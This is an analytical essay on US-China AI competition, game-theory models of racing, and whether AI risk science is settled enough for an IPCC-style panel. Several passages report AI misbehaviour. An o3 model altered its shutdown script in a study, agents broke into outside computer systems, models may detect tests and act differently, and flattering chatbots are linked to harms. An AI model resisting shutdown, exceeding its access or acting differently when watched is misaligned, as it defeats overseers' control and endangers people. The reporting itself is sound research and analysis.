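Many officials describe AI as a race. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2026. SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". China's latest five-year plan has similar language about the need to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). If this view is right, the worst choice for either side is to hold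 back alone, and an agreement would need inspectors who can expose cheating.

Others think both sides share the danger. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a government which expects superintelligence to be decisive should also expect its rivals to consider war to prevent defeat, and should fear losing control of its own system. They conclude that the United States and China face an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma.

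A race can make the shared danger worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how far to neglect precautions. Neglect improves a team's chance of finishing first but makes a disaster more likely if it does. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with how strongly each opposes another winning. It also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to neglect precautions. Openness between rivals can therefore increase the danger, though sharing warnings about accidents is less likely to do so than sharing news of who is ahead.

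Beliefs about loss of control can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a side's payoff is 3 if both restrain, 4 if it builds alone, 2 if both build and 1 if only its rival builds. Suppose also that if anyone builds, both sides bear an expected loss *x*, which is the probability of losing control multiplied by the damage, and that a second builder adds no danger. If *x* is below 1, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. If *x* is above 1, a side that restrains rather than builds gains *x* − 1 if its rival also restrains and loses 1 if its rival builds. It should therefore restrain if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is at least 1/*x*.

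| Outcome for one side | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1.5 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both build | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Confidence it needs in the rival | None is enough | Two-thirds | One quarter |

If losing control would do damage of 30 on this scale, *x* passes 1 when the probability is just over 3 per cent, and reaches 4 at about 13 per cent. Mutual restraint can therefore be the best outcome for both governments even if they think a disaster unlikely. But fear alone does not bring restraint about. Even in the last column, a side that is sure its rival will build does better to build as well, because the danger exists either way. The less worried government can also prevent restraint on its own. If Washington put *x* at 4 and Beijing put it at 0.5, Beijing would build regardless, and Washington,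 knowing this, would follow. A common assessment of the risk could therefore matter a great deal, even if it changed no one's obligations.

The assumption that a second builder adds no danger favours racing. If a country's own project adds more than 1 to the expected loss, it should stop even when its rival continues. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which the United States could do alone. Bessent assumes instead that an American lead reduces the danger by supplying better defences. That is plausible for cyberattacks. For loss of control, a lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions, and the model of Armstrong and his co-authors suggests that a narrow lead encourages less caution.

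### The Baruch Plan and restraint between unequals

The payoffs so far treat the rivals as equals, but in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about ten of them. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to a UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage even the uranium mines, and the Security Council's permanent members could not veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only once the control system was working.

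Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out controls. Each sequence favoured the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and stopped its own research while the Americans kept their bombs, and American scientists would have known how to build more even after those were destroyed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed the world's only arsenal without a way to check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect against Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

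In the prisoner's dilemma above, detection made restraint the better choice because restraint was worth 3 and a side caught cheating got only 2. If a freeze is worth just 1.5 to the side that is behind, that side will build even if it is certain to be caught, and better inspection will not stop it. The side that is ahead has to make the agreement worth more to the weaker side, by giving up part of its lead or by offering something else. Soviet leaders accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when they had roughly caught up with the United States. The NPT did freeze an unequal position, but its non-nuclear members received access to civilian technology, and many of them already relied on a superpower's protection.

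Stalin might have refused any plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The episode therefore cannot show that fairer terms would have succeeded, but it does show why the side that is behind distrusts a proposal to stop now, even from people who sincerely fear the technology.

A general slowdown in AI would look similar from Beijing. The United States has far more computing power, and Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington is also using export controls to try to keep it behind. Cui Fan, a professor of international economics in Beijing, told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit*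 (2026) that the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. An American offer to freeze AI at present levels would fit that description.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue of 2026 in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American team and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are nearly identical except that one refers to SI and the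 other to AI.

The agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and does not limit what either country may develop. War on the Rocks therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other's moves. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

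An incident channel would be useful if an AI system did something its owners had not ordered. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if such agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not under attack. Both would gain from a prompt explanation, and either could provide one without giving up any capability. This part of the relationship is an assurance problem, and the two governments have treated it that way.

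Bessent set out further aims in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Straits Times carried the same remarks from Agence France-Presse. None of these aims involved slowing AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the US lead made him more willing to talk, but called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

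Competition intensified in the days before the leaders met again. On 15 November the US State Department published a declaration by ten members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. China had launched its own group in July, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but notes that Pax Silica is not binding and that some countries, such as Kazakhstan, belong to both.

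Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the remarks it reports include no military rule or slowdown. Trump favoured "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

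Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is easiest to believe about nuclear launches, because the United States and China had already agreed in 2024 to keep that decision in human hands, and neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. In conventional fighting, however, a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. In September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. For such operations the rule looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain by cheating in secret. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone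 would monitor the rule or which operations count as major.

Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. They had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told Agence France-Presse that the channel's value would depend on who answers at each end and on how the text defines an incident, which might be a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

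## How settled climate science was in 1990 and AI risk science is today

Governments that disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is may also disagree about whether they are in a race or face a shared threat. A scientific panel could narrow the disagreement about danger, and the IPCC is the usual precedent. Sceptics reply that AI lacks the kind of science such a panel needs. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

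1. The IPCC worked because the science of climate change was settled.
2. The science of AI risk is not settled.
3. An IPCC for AI therefore cannot work.

The conclusion follows only if the IPCC needed settled science, which may have been helpful but not essential. The panel's first report, in 1990, is the best test. Governments began negotiating the climate convention within a year of the report and signed the convention in 1992, so what scientists knew in 1990 was enough for governments to agree on a treaty.

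### What the IPCC knew in 1990

The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* sorted the findings of the panel's physical scientists by how sure they were. They were certain that a natural greenhouse effect warms the Earth, because gases such as carbon dioxide absorb some of the infrared radiation that the sun-warmed ground gives off. They were also certain that human activity was adding to these gases and that this would warm the surface further. The concentration of carbon dioxide had risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 353 in 1990. The scientists calculated "with confidence" that holding it at 353 would take an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent.

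They were less sure about the rate of warming. Their models predicted about 0.3°C per decade over the next century if governments did little, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. Clouds alone made the size of the warming uncertain by a factor of two. They had little confidence in regional forecasts, and they warned of surprises, since nobody had predicted the hole that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

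The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, took no position on whether people had already changed the climate. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, about as much as the climate varies naturally. The warming could therefore be largely natural, or natural cooling could have hidden a larger human effect. The assessment considered unequivocal detection of the human effect unlikely for a decade or more.

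A rough calculation shows why the warming measured by 1990 could not confirm the theory of greenhouse warming. If *S* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a rise in concentration from *C*₀ to *C* eventually warms the planet by *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀). The rise from 280 to 353 parts per million is a third of a doubling on this scale. The IPCC's best estimate of *S* was 2.5°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, so carbon dioxide alone should eventually cause about 0.8°C of warming, with a range of 0.5 to 1.5°C. Thermometers showed less warming than the best estimate, but this did not refute the theory, because oceans take decades to warm and sulphur particles from burning coal cool the surface.

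### From Arrhenius to attribution

The physics of greenhouse warming was much older than the IPCC. In 1859 John Tyndall, an Irish physicist, measured how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb infrared radiation. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist trying to explain the ice ages, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. In 1958 Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian mountain, which showed the concentration rising year after year. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared the available climate models for the US National Academy of Sciences and put the warming from a doubling at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990 and 2001 (IPCC 2007). In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C.

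Attribution required a different kind of evidence, because scientists had to show that natural causes could not produce the observed pattern of warming. A stronger Sun, for example, would warm the atmosphere at every height, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Researchers ran climate models with natural influences alone, then with human emissions added, and compared both results with the measurements. The IPCC's conclusions became firmer over three decades.

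| Year | The IPCC's conclusion on human influence | State of the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could be largely natural | No climate treaty |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | Framework convention signed in 1992, in force since 1994 |
| 2001 | Most of the warming of the past 50 years is attributable to human activities | Kyoto Protocol adopted in 1997 |
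| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is very likely due to human-made greenhouse gases | Kyoto Protocol in force since 2005 |
| 2021 | Human influence on the warming is unequivocal | Paris Agreement in force since 2016 |

Governments therefore signed the convention three years before the IPCC first attributed any warming to people. They wrote into it that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. The 1990 report also had errors. According to the IPCC's own history, it did not predict the end of CFCs and missed the importance of dust and of smoke from burning vegetation. Warming since 1990 has been roughly 0.2°C a decade, the bottom of the report's predicted range.

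Still, the uncertainty helped keep binding targets out of the convention. The American government opposed them, arguing in part that the science was incomplete. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets after the 1995 finding, which the IPCC says was key input to the negotiations. But firmer science did not guarantee commitment, since the United States never ratified the protocol.

The history of climate science suggests that "settled" covers three properties, which the premise about the IPCC treats as one. Scientists can know how a harm would arise, agree on how to measure its causes, and trace harm that has already happened to its cause. In 1990 climate scientists knew the mechanism and agreed on how to measure the causes, but they could not yet attribute any warming to people.

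### What the assessments find on AI

Two international assessments cover AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, has contributions from more than 100 experts and belongs to a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 British summit. According to a passage reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), some of the risks the report covers are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. The other assessment, the July report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), lists the subjects on which the panel's members cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and productivity, the misuse of biology and chemistry by private groups, and the path from individual conversations with AI to changes in society.

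The grades in this table draw on both assessments and on events since.

| Subject | Mechanism | Measurements | Observed harm traced to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change in 1990 | Known, but its strength uncertain by a factor of three | Agreed for gases and global temperature | No |
| Large cyberattacks with AI | Known | Good for skill at finding flaws, poor for the balance between attack and defence | Yes, for individual intrusions |
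| AI-assisted biological weapons | Partly known | Indirect | No known case |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Poor | Agents have broken rules, without catastrophe |
| Erosion of reliable information | Known for persuading individuals, not for whole societies | Poor | Disputed |
| Job displacement | Known for single tasks, not for economies | Partial and conflicting | Disputed |
| Concentration of power | Plausible, hard to test | Good for market shares and computing power | No |
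| Military advantage | Outside the UN panel's remit | Outside the UN panel's remit | Outside the UN panel's remit |

Among AI risks, the science of AI-enabled cyberattacks comes closest to climate science in 1990. It is ahead on attribution, since the UN panel reports that criminals have used AI in attacks. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help someone exploit it, and testers can count the flaws. On CyberGym, which asks AI agents to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. It is much harder to say whether AI makes the world less secure, because defenders use the same skill. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

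The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a real pathogen, they rely on written questions, harmless substitutes and partial laboratory tasks, none of which measures the chance that an attack would succeed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models under stricter safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

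Researchers disagree about how to interpret even simple experiments on loss of control. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian group, gave OpenAI's o3 model some mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model altered the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance went away when they made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. Palisade later reported that some models resisted even under explicit instructions. Both groups agree that the behaviour occurs but disagree about its cause, which matters for predicting what more capable systems would do.

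AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the February assessment, records that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents show that AI systems can exceed their limits outside an experiment, but not how the danger grows with a model's abilities. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda set out by a meeting of safety researchers, still lists a way to assess the risk of losing control as work to be done.

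Controlled experiments on AI persuasion give clear results. The UN panel cites research in which further training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive and better prompts added another 27 per cent. False claims persuaded people as well as true ones. But these results may not hold in elections, because voters don't just read what researchers show them and also have friends, newspapers and settled loyalties. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference, and experts still dispute how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

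Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also warns that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Economic forecasts vary even more, and by more than the factor of three that separated climate scientists' estimates in 1990. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1 per cent to productivity in ten years, while in one model of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages collapse.

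Some harms to individuals are easier to trace. The panel links chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and families have sued the companies. Courts can examine each case using the record of the conversation. These cases provide little evidence about the risk of pandemics or loss of control, the reasons most often given for an international agency.

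AI risk science is less settled today than climate science was in 1990, in large part because AI risk is poorly measured. The IPCC's scientists had three separate temperature records, one from land and two from the oceans, and all three agreed. Any country could measure carbon dioxide in the air. AI developers, by contrast, design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose what to show governments. The test answers may have been in a model's training data, and a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

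Public statements have sometimes been firmer than the assessments. "The science is here," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said when the panel published its report, according to UN News (2026). Co-chair Maria Ressa said that the panel had included findings only where there was broad scientific consensus, The National reported. Much of that consensus is about what remains unknown. In Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, says that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a good reason for caution, but it differs from the 1990 finding that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, because it does not tell governments how dangerous AI is.

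### What AI researchers believe

The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a Californian research group. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean about 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. It asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than AI causing them in any way. The difference suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate and that the wording shaped their answers.

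The researchers' dates for powerful AI were just as sensitive to wording. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance for the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, by 2116.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating people who build AI as if they could foresee its consequences. They also argue that a single probability hides uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. Of these, 7.6 per cent started the questionnaire, and the analysis covered 4,260 completed responses. The most common answer was malicious use, at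 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named problems of alignment and control. In a separate question, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The open-ended question measures priorities, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Both surveys also have sampling weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English, and more than nine in ten of the people they contacted did not respond. Those who did may care more about the subject than those who didn't. The answers also predate the intrusions of 2026, so they may understate present concern about AI agents.

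In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts knew the fewest ideas of this kind. Field takes this as a sign that better explanation would help. But people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it, and a survey of 111 people cannot show whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

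Climate scientists were not unanimous when governments negotiated the convention. In a 1991 Gallup poll of 400 American meteorologists and geophysicists, about two-thirds thought human-induced warming was under way, about a tenth disagreed and the rest were undecided. They disagreed about whether an effect they understood had become visible, whereas AI researchers disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be.

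### Whether governments need settled science

Waiting for settled science can be dangerous. The IPCC's scientists warned in 1990 that by the time they could detect the human effect, the world would be committed to considerably more warming. Carbon dioxide was rising by 1.8 parts per million a year, so a decade's delay would add 18. Even if all emissions had stopped in 1990, about half of the human-made increase would still have been in the air in 2100. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the same problem in AI an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must decide with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. For example, nobody can recall a model's released weights once the harm becomes clear.

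Taken alone, this reasoning would justify action against any imaginable danger. In 1990, global warming was more than speculation because the mechanism was known and greenhouse gas concentrations were rising. Cyberattacks meet a similar standard, and loss of control meets it in part, because AI systems have shown some of the behaviour that theorists predicted. Where the evidence is thinner, governments can start with measures that would be worth having even if the danger proved small. The panel suggests reporting incidents and tracking how systems behave after release, much as regulators do with medicines. Both measures would also produce some of the missing evidence.

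AI risk science has no theory comparable to the physics that let the IPCC estimate in 1990 what different policies would achieve. The IPCC projected that with little control of emissions, the world would warm by about 0.3°C a decade. Under three scenarios with progressively tighter controls, the rate would fall to about 0.2°C, just above 0.1°C, and about 0.1°C. Nobody can make similar projections for a limit on training compute, because no known equation links the size of a training run to the probability of a catastrophe. An AI panel could report what current models do in tests, but it couldn't tell governments how much a given limit would reduce the risk.

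Governments have sometimes acted without a full theory. Doctors showed that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, long before biologists understood the process in detail. Researchers could study job losses from AI the same way, by following many workers in many countries. But there are no cases to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened, so statistics help least with the risks most often cited in support of an international agency.

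Nuclear treaties offer a different precedent, because governments signed them without agreeing on the probability of war. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought it had been no more than one in a hundred. Governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within a year of the crisis. Scientists had not settled how dangerous fallout was either. In 1958 the UN radiation committee's estimates of how much leukaemia fallout would cause started at zero, because nobody knew whether very small doses did any harm.

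American and Soviet leaders disagreed about the odds of a nuclear disaster, but they understood what a nuclear weapon would do to a city. AI researchers disagree about both the odds and the effects of an AI disaster. The nuclear precedent therefore supports early agreements on cyberattacks and biological weapons, whose effects are familiar, better than it supports an agreement on loss of control.

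Even for loss of control, governments would not need to agree on a number. In the earlier example of two rivals, a side that trusted the other did better to hold back once it put the probability of losing control above about 3 per cent. Governments that put the risk at 5 per cent and 50 per cent could therefore sign the same treaty, but one that put it at 1 per cent would not. A panel would help most by producing evidence on whether the risk is above or below the threshold, which could change the minds of governments that are wrong in either direction. It could leave the exact figure open. The AI Impacts survey suggests this would take a lot of work, since half of the researchers who answered its general question put the risk at 5 per cent or less.

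## How scientific panels reach an agreed account

A scientific panel can narrow a disagreement between governments only if those governments accept its account of the evidence. In 2003 David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who studied how research influences environmental policy, proposed three criteria for judging such work. Credibility means the science is sound. Salience means an assessment answers decision-makers' questions in time to be useful. Legitimacy means the people affected regard the process as fair and open to their views. They also warned that improving one can damage another. For example, giving government officials a say over a panel's text may make it more legitimate but less credible.

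### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC, whose members are governments, has written procedures for producing a report (IPCC 2013). Experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, budget and timetable. This makes the report more relevant to governments because they can ask for what they need to know, but it also gives them a chance to keep a subject out.

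Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Bureaus, committees elected by the governments, choose from these lists and may add other experts. They must aim for a range of scientific views and normally include at least two authors from developing countries in each team. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, had more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, and drew on tens of thousands of articles.

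Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and governments and experts comment on the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Authors must identify competing views that have significant scientific support. The review editors, who oversee each chapter's response to comments, must make sure that an annex describes any serious differences that remain (IPCC, 2024).

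Authors express uncertainty on two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors choose the level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among studies (low, medium or high). Likelihood expresses a probability in words, and authors use it only when they can estimate that probability from data, models or expert judgement.

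| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's 2021 estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, for example, is a "likely" range, so there may be as much as a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues found that volunteers who read IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's minimum of 90 per cent.

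### What government approval buys and costs

Governments accept an IPCC report's chapters as a whole but approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Acceptance means they consider the chapters comprehensive and balanced, without having discussed each sentence. Approval means they have agreed on every sentence by consensus, in a meeting with the scientists, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, and the lead authors advise on whether it is.

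A government that has approved a finding cannot easily call it doubtful a year later. Buck and colleagues write that countries usually do not question the approved account in UN climate negotiations, which also work by consensus. Mach, Freeman and colleagues say that approval gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the knowledge. This would be especially valuable for AI because, if Washington and Beijing had both approved a sentence on the danger of losing control of it, each would have more reason to believe that the other took the danger seriously, as an assurance game requires.

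Governments can still disown a report if they are willing to accept the political consequences. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) reports that the United States refused to endorse the findings of the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait prevented a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

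Summaries can lose content when governments approve them. After governments met in 2014 to approve the summary on cutting emissions, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's lead authors, complained that they had removed almost three-quarters of the text on international cooperation because each passage made some government uncomfortable. His chapter kept the material, but few negotiators read whole chapters. Delegates from the United States, China and Saudi Arabia also weakened the summary that completed the sixth assessment, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

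Mach and colleagues compared successive versions of several summaries and found that government review generally made them longer, by at least 17 per cent in recent assessments. But a word count does not show whether the additions clarified or obscured the findings, and the 2014 cuts removed the passages most relevant to treaty negotiators.

### The two AI assessments

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to the UK government, thirty countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN have representatives on his advisory panel. Unlike the IPCC's governments, these advisers have no power to approve the text. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the chair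 has full editorial control. They also record that Ireland's representative published a short dissent from the 2024 interim report, finding its tone "excessively negative".

The UN panel has a broader mandate, covering AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and governments have more say in who sits on it. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 members, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They serve as individuals, and the resolution gives governments no power to approve or change what they write. The panel's co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, hear governments' views at Assembly meetings up to twice a year. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms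 when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology.

Member states adopted that resolution without a vote in August 2025. The appointments the following February, from more than 2,600 candidates, were more contentious. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, an American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The delegate also called the selection opaque. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists nevertheless sit on the panel in a personal capacity.

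| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Bureaus that governments elect choose the authors | Britain commissioned the report under Bengio; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair, after hearing the advisers | The panel itself |
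| Evidence admitted | Mainly peer-reviewed work; unpublished material if reviewers can see it | Published work that the writers judge to be of high quality | Existing research, including developers' published results |
| How dissent appears | Competing views in the text, and annexes | Disagreements noted in the text; an adviser has published a dissent | A general notice that members need not endorse every point |
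| Who stands aside | The United States, which announced its withdrawal in 2026 | Most countries have no seat on the advisory panel | The United States objected to the appointments |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger claim to worldwide legitimacy. It cites a finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It is weaker among the states that matter most for frontier AI, since the United States has rejected its authority. Its mandate also excludes military AI, which makes its work less salient to governments that see AI chiefly as a national security issue.

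The panel is also vague about its members' disagreements. It describes its first report as a "broad consensus" that does not commit any member to every point, so a reader cannot tell whether one member or fifteen doubted a given finding. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that this obscures the disagreements the panel was meant to document. They ask the panel to publish how it decides when members disagree, and to use calibrated language like the IPCC's. The IPCC's confidence scale would suit AI better than its likelihood scale, because nobody can yet derive a probability of losing control from data, but scientists can say that the evidence is limited and agreement is low.

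Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to publish its members' financial and professional interests. The resolution requires members to disclose these when they are nominated and afterwards, but not to the public. The IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, though a standing committee reviews them. The critics say they have no evidence that industry or any donor has captured the panel. Its funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth.

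### Evidence that companies hold

Developers hold much of the evidence on frontier AI and have commercial reasons to keep it private. According to the UN panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2025. Some methods of checking a model also depend on the developer's cooperation. For example, researchers can train a program to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity, but outsiders can test that program on a closed model only if the developer gives them access.

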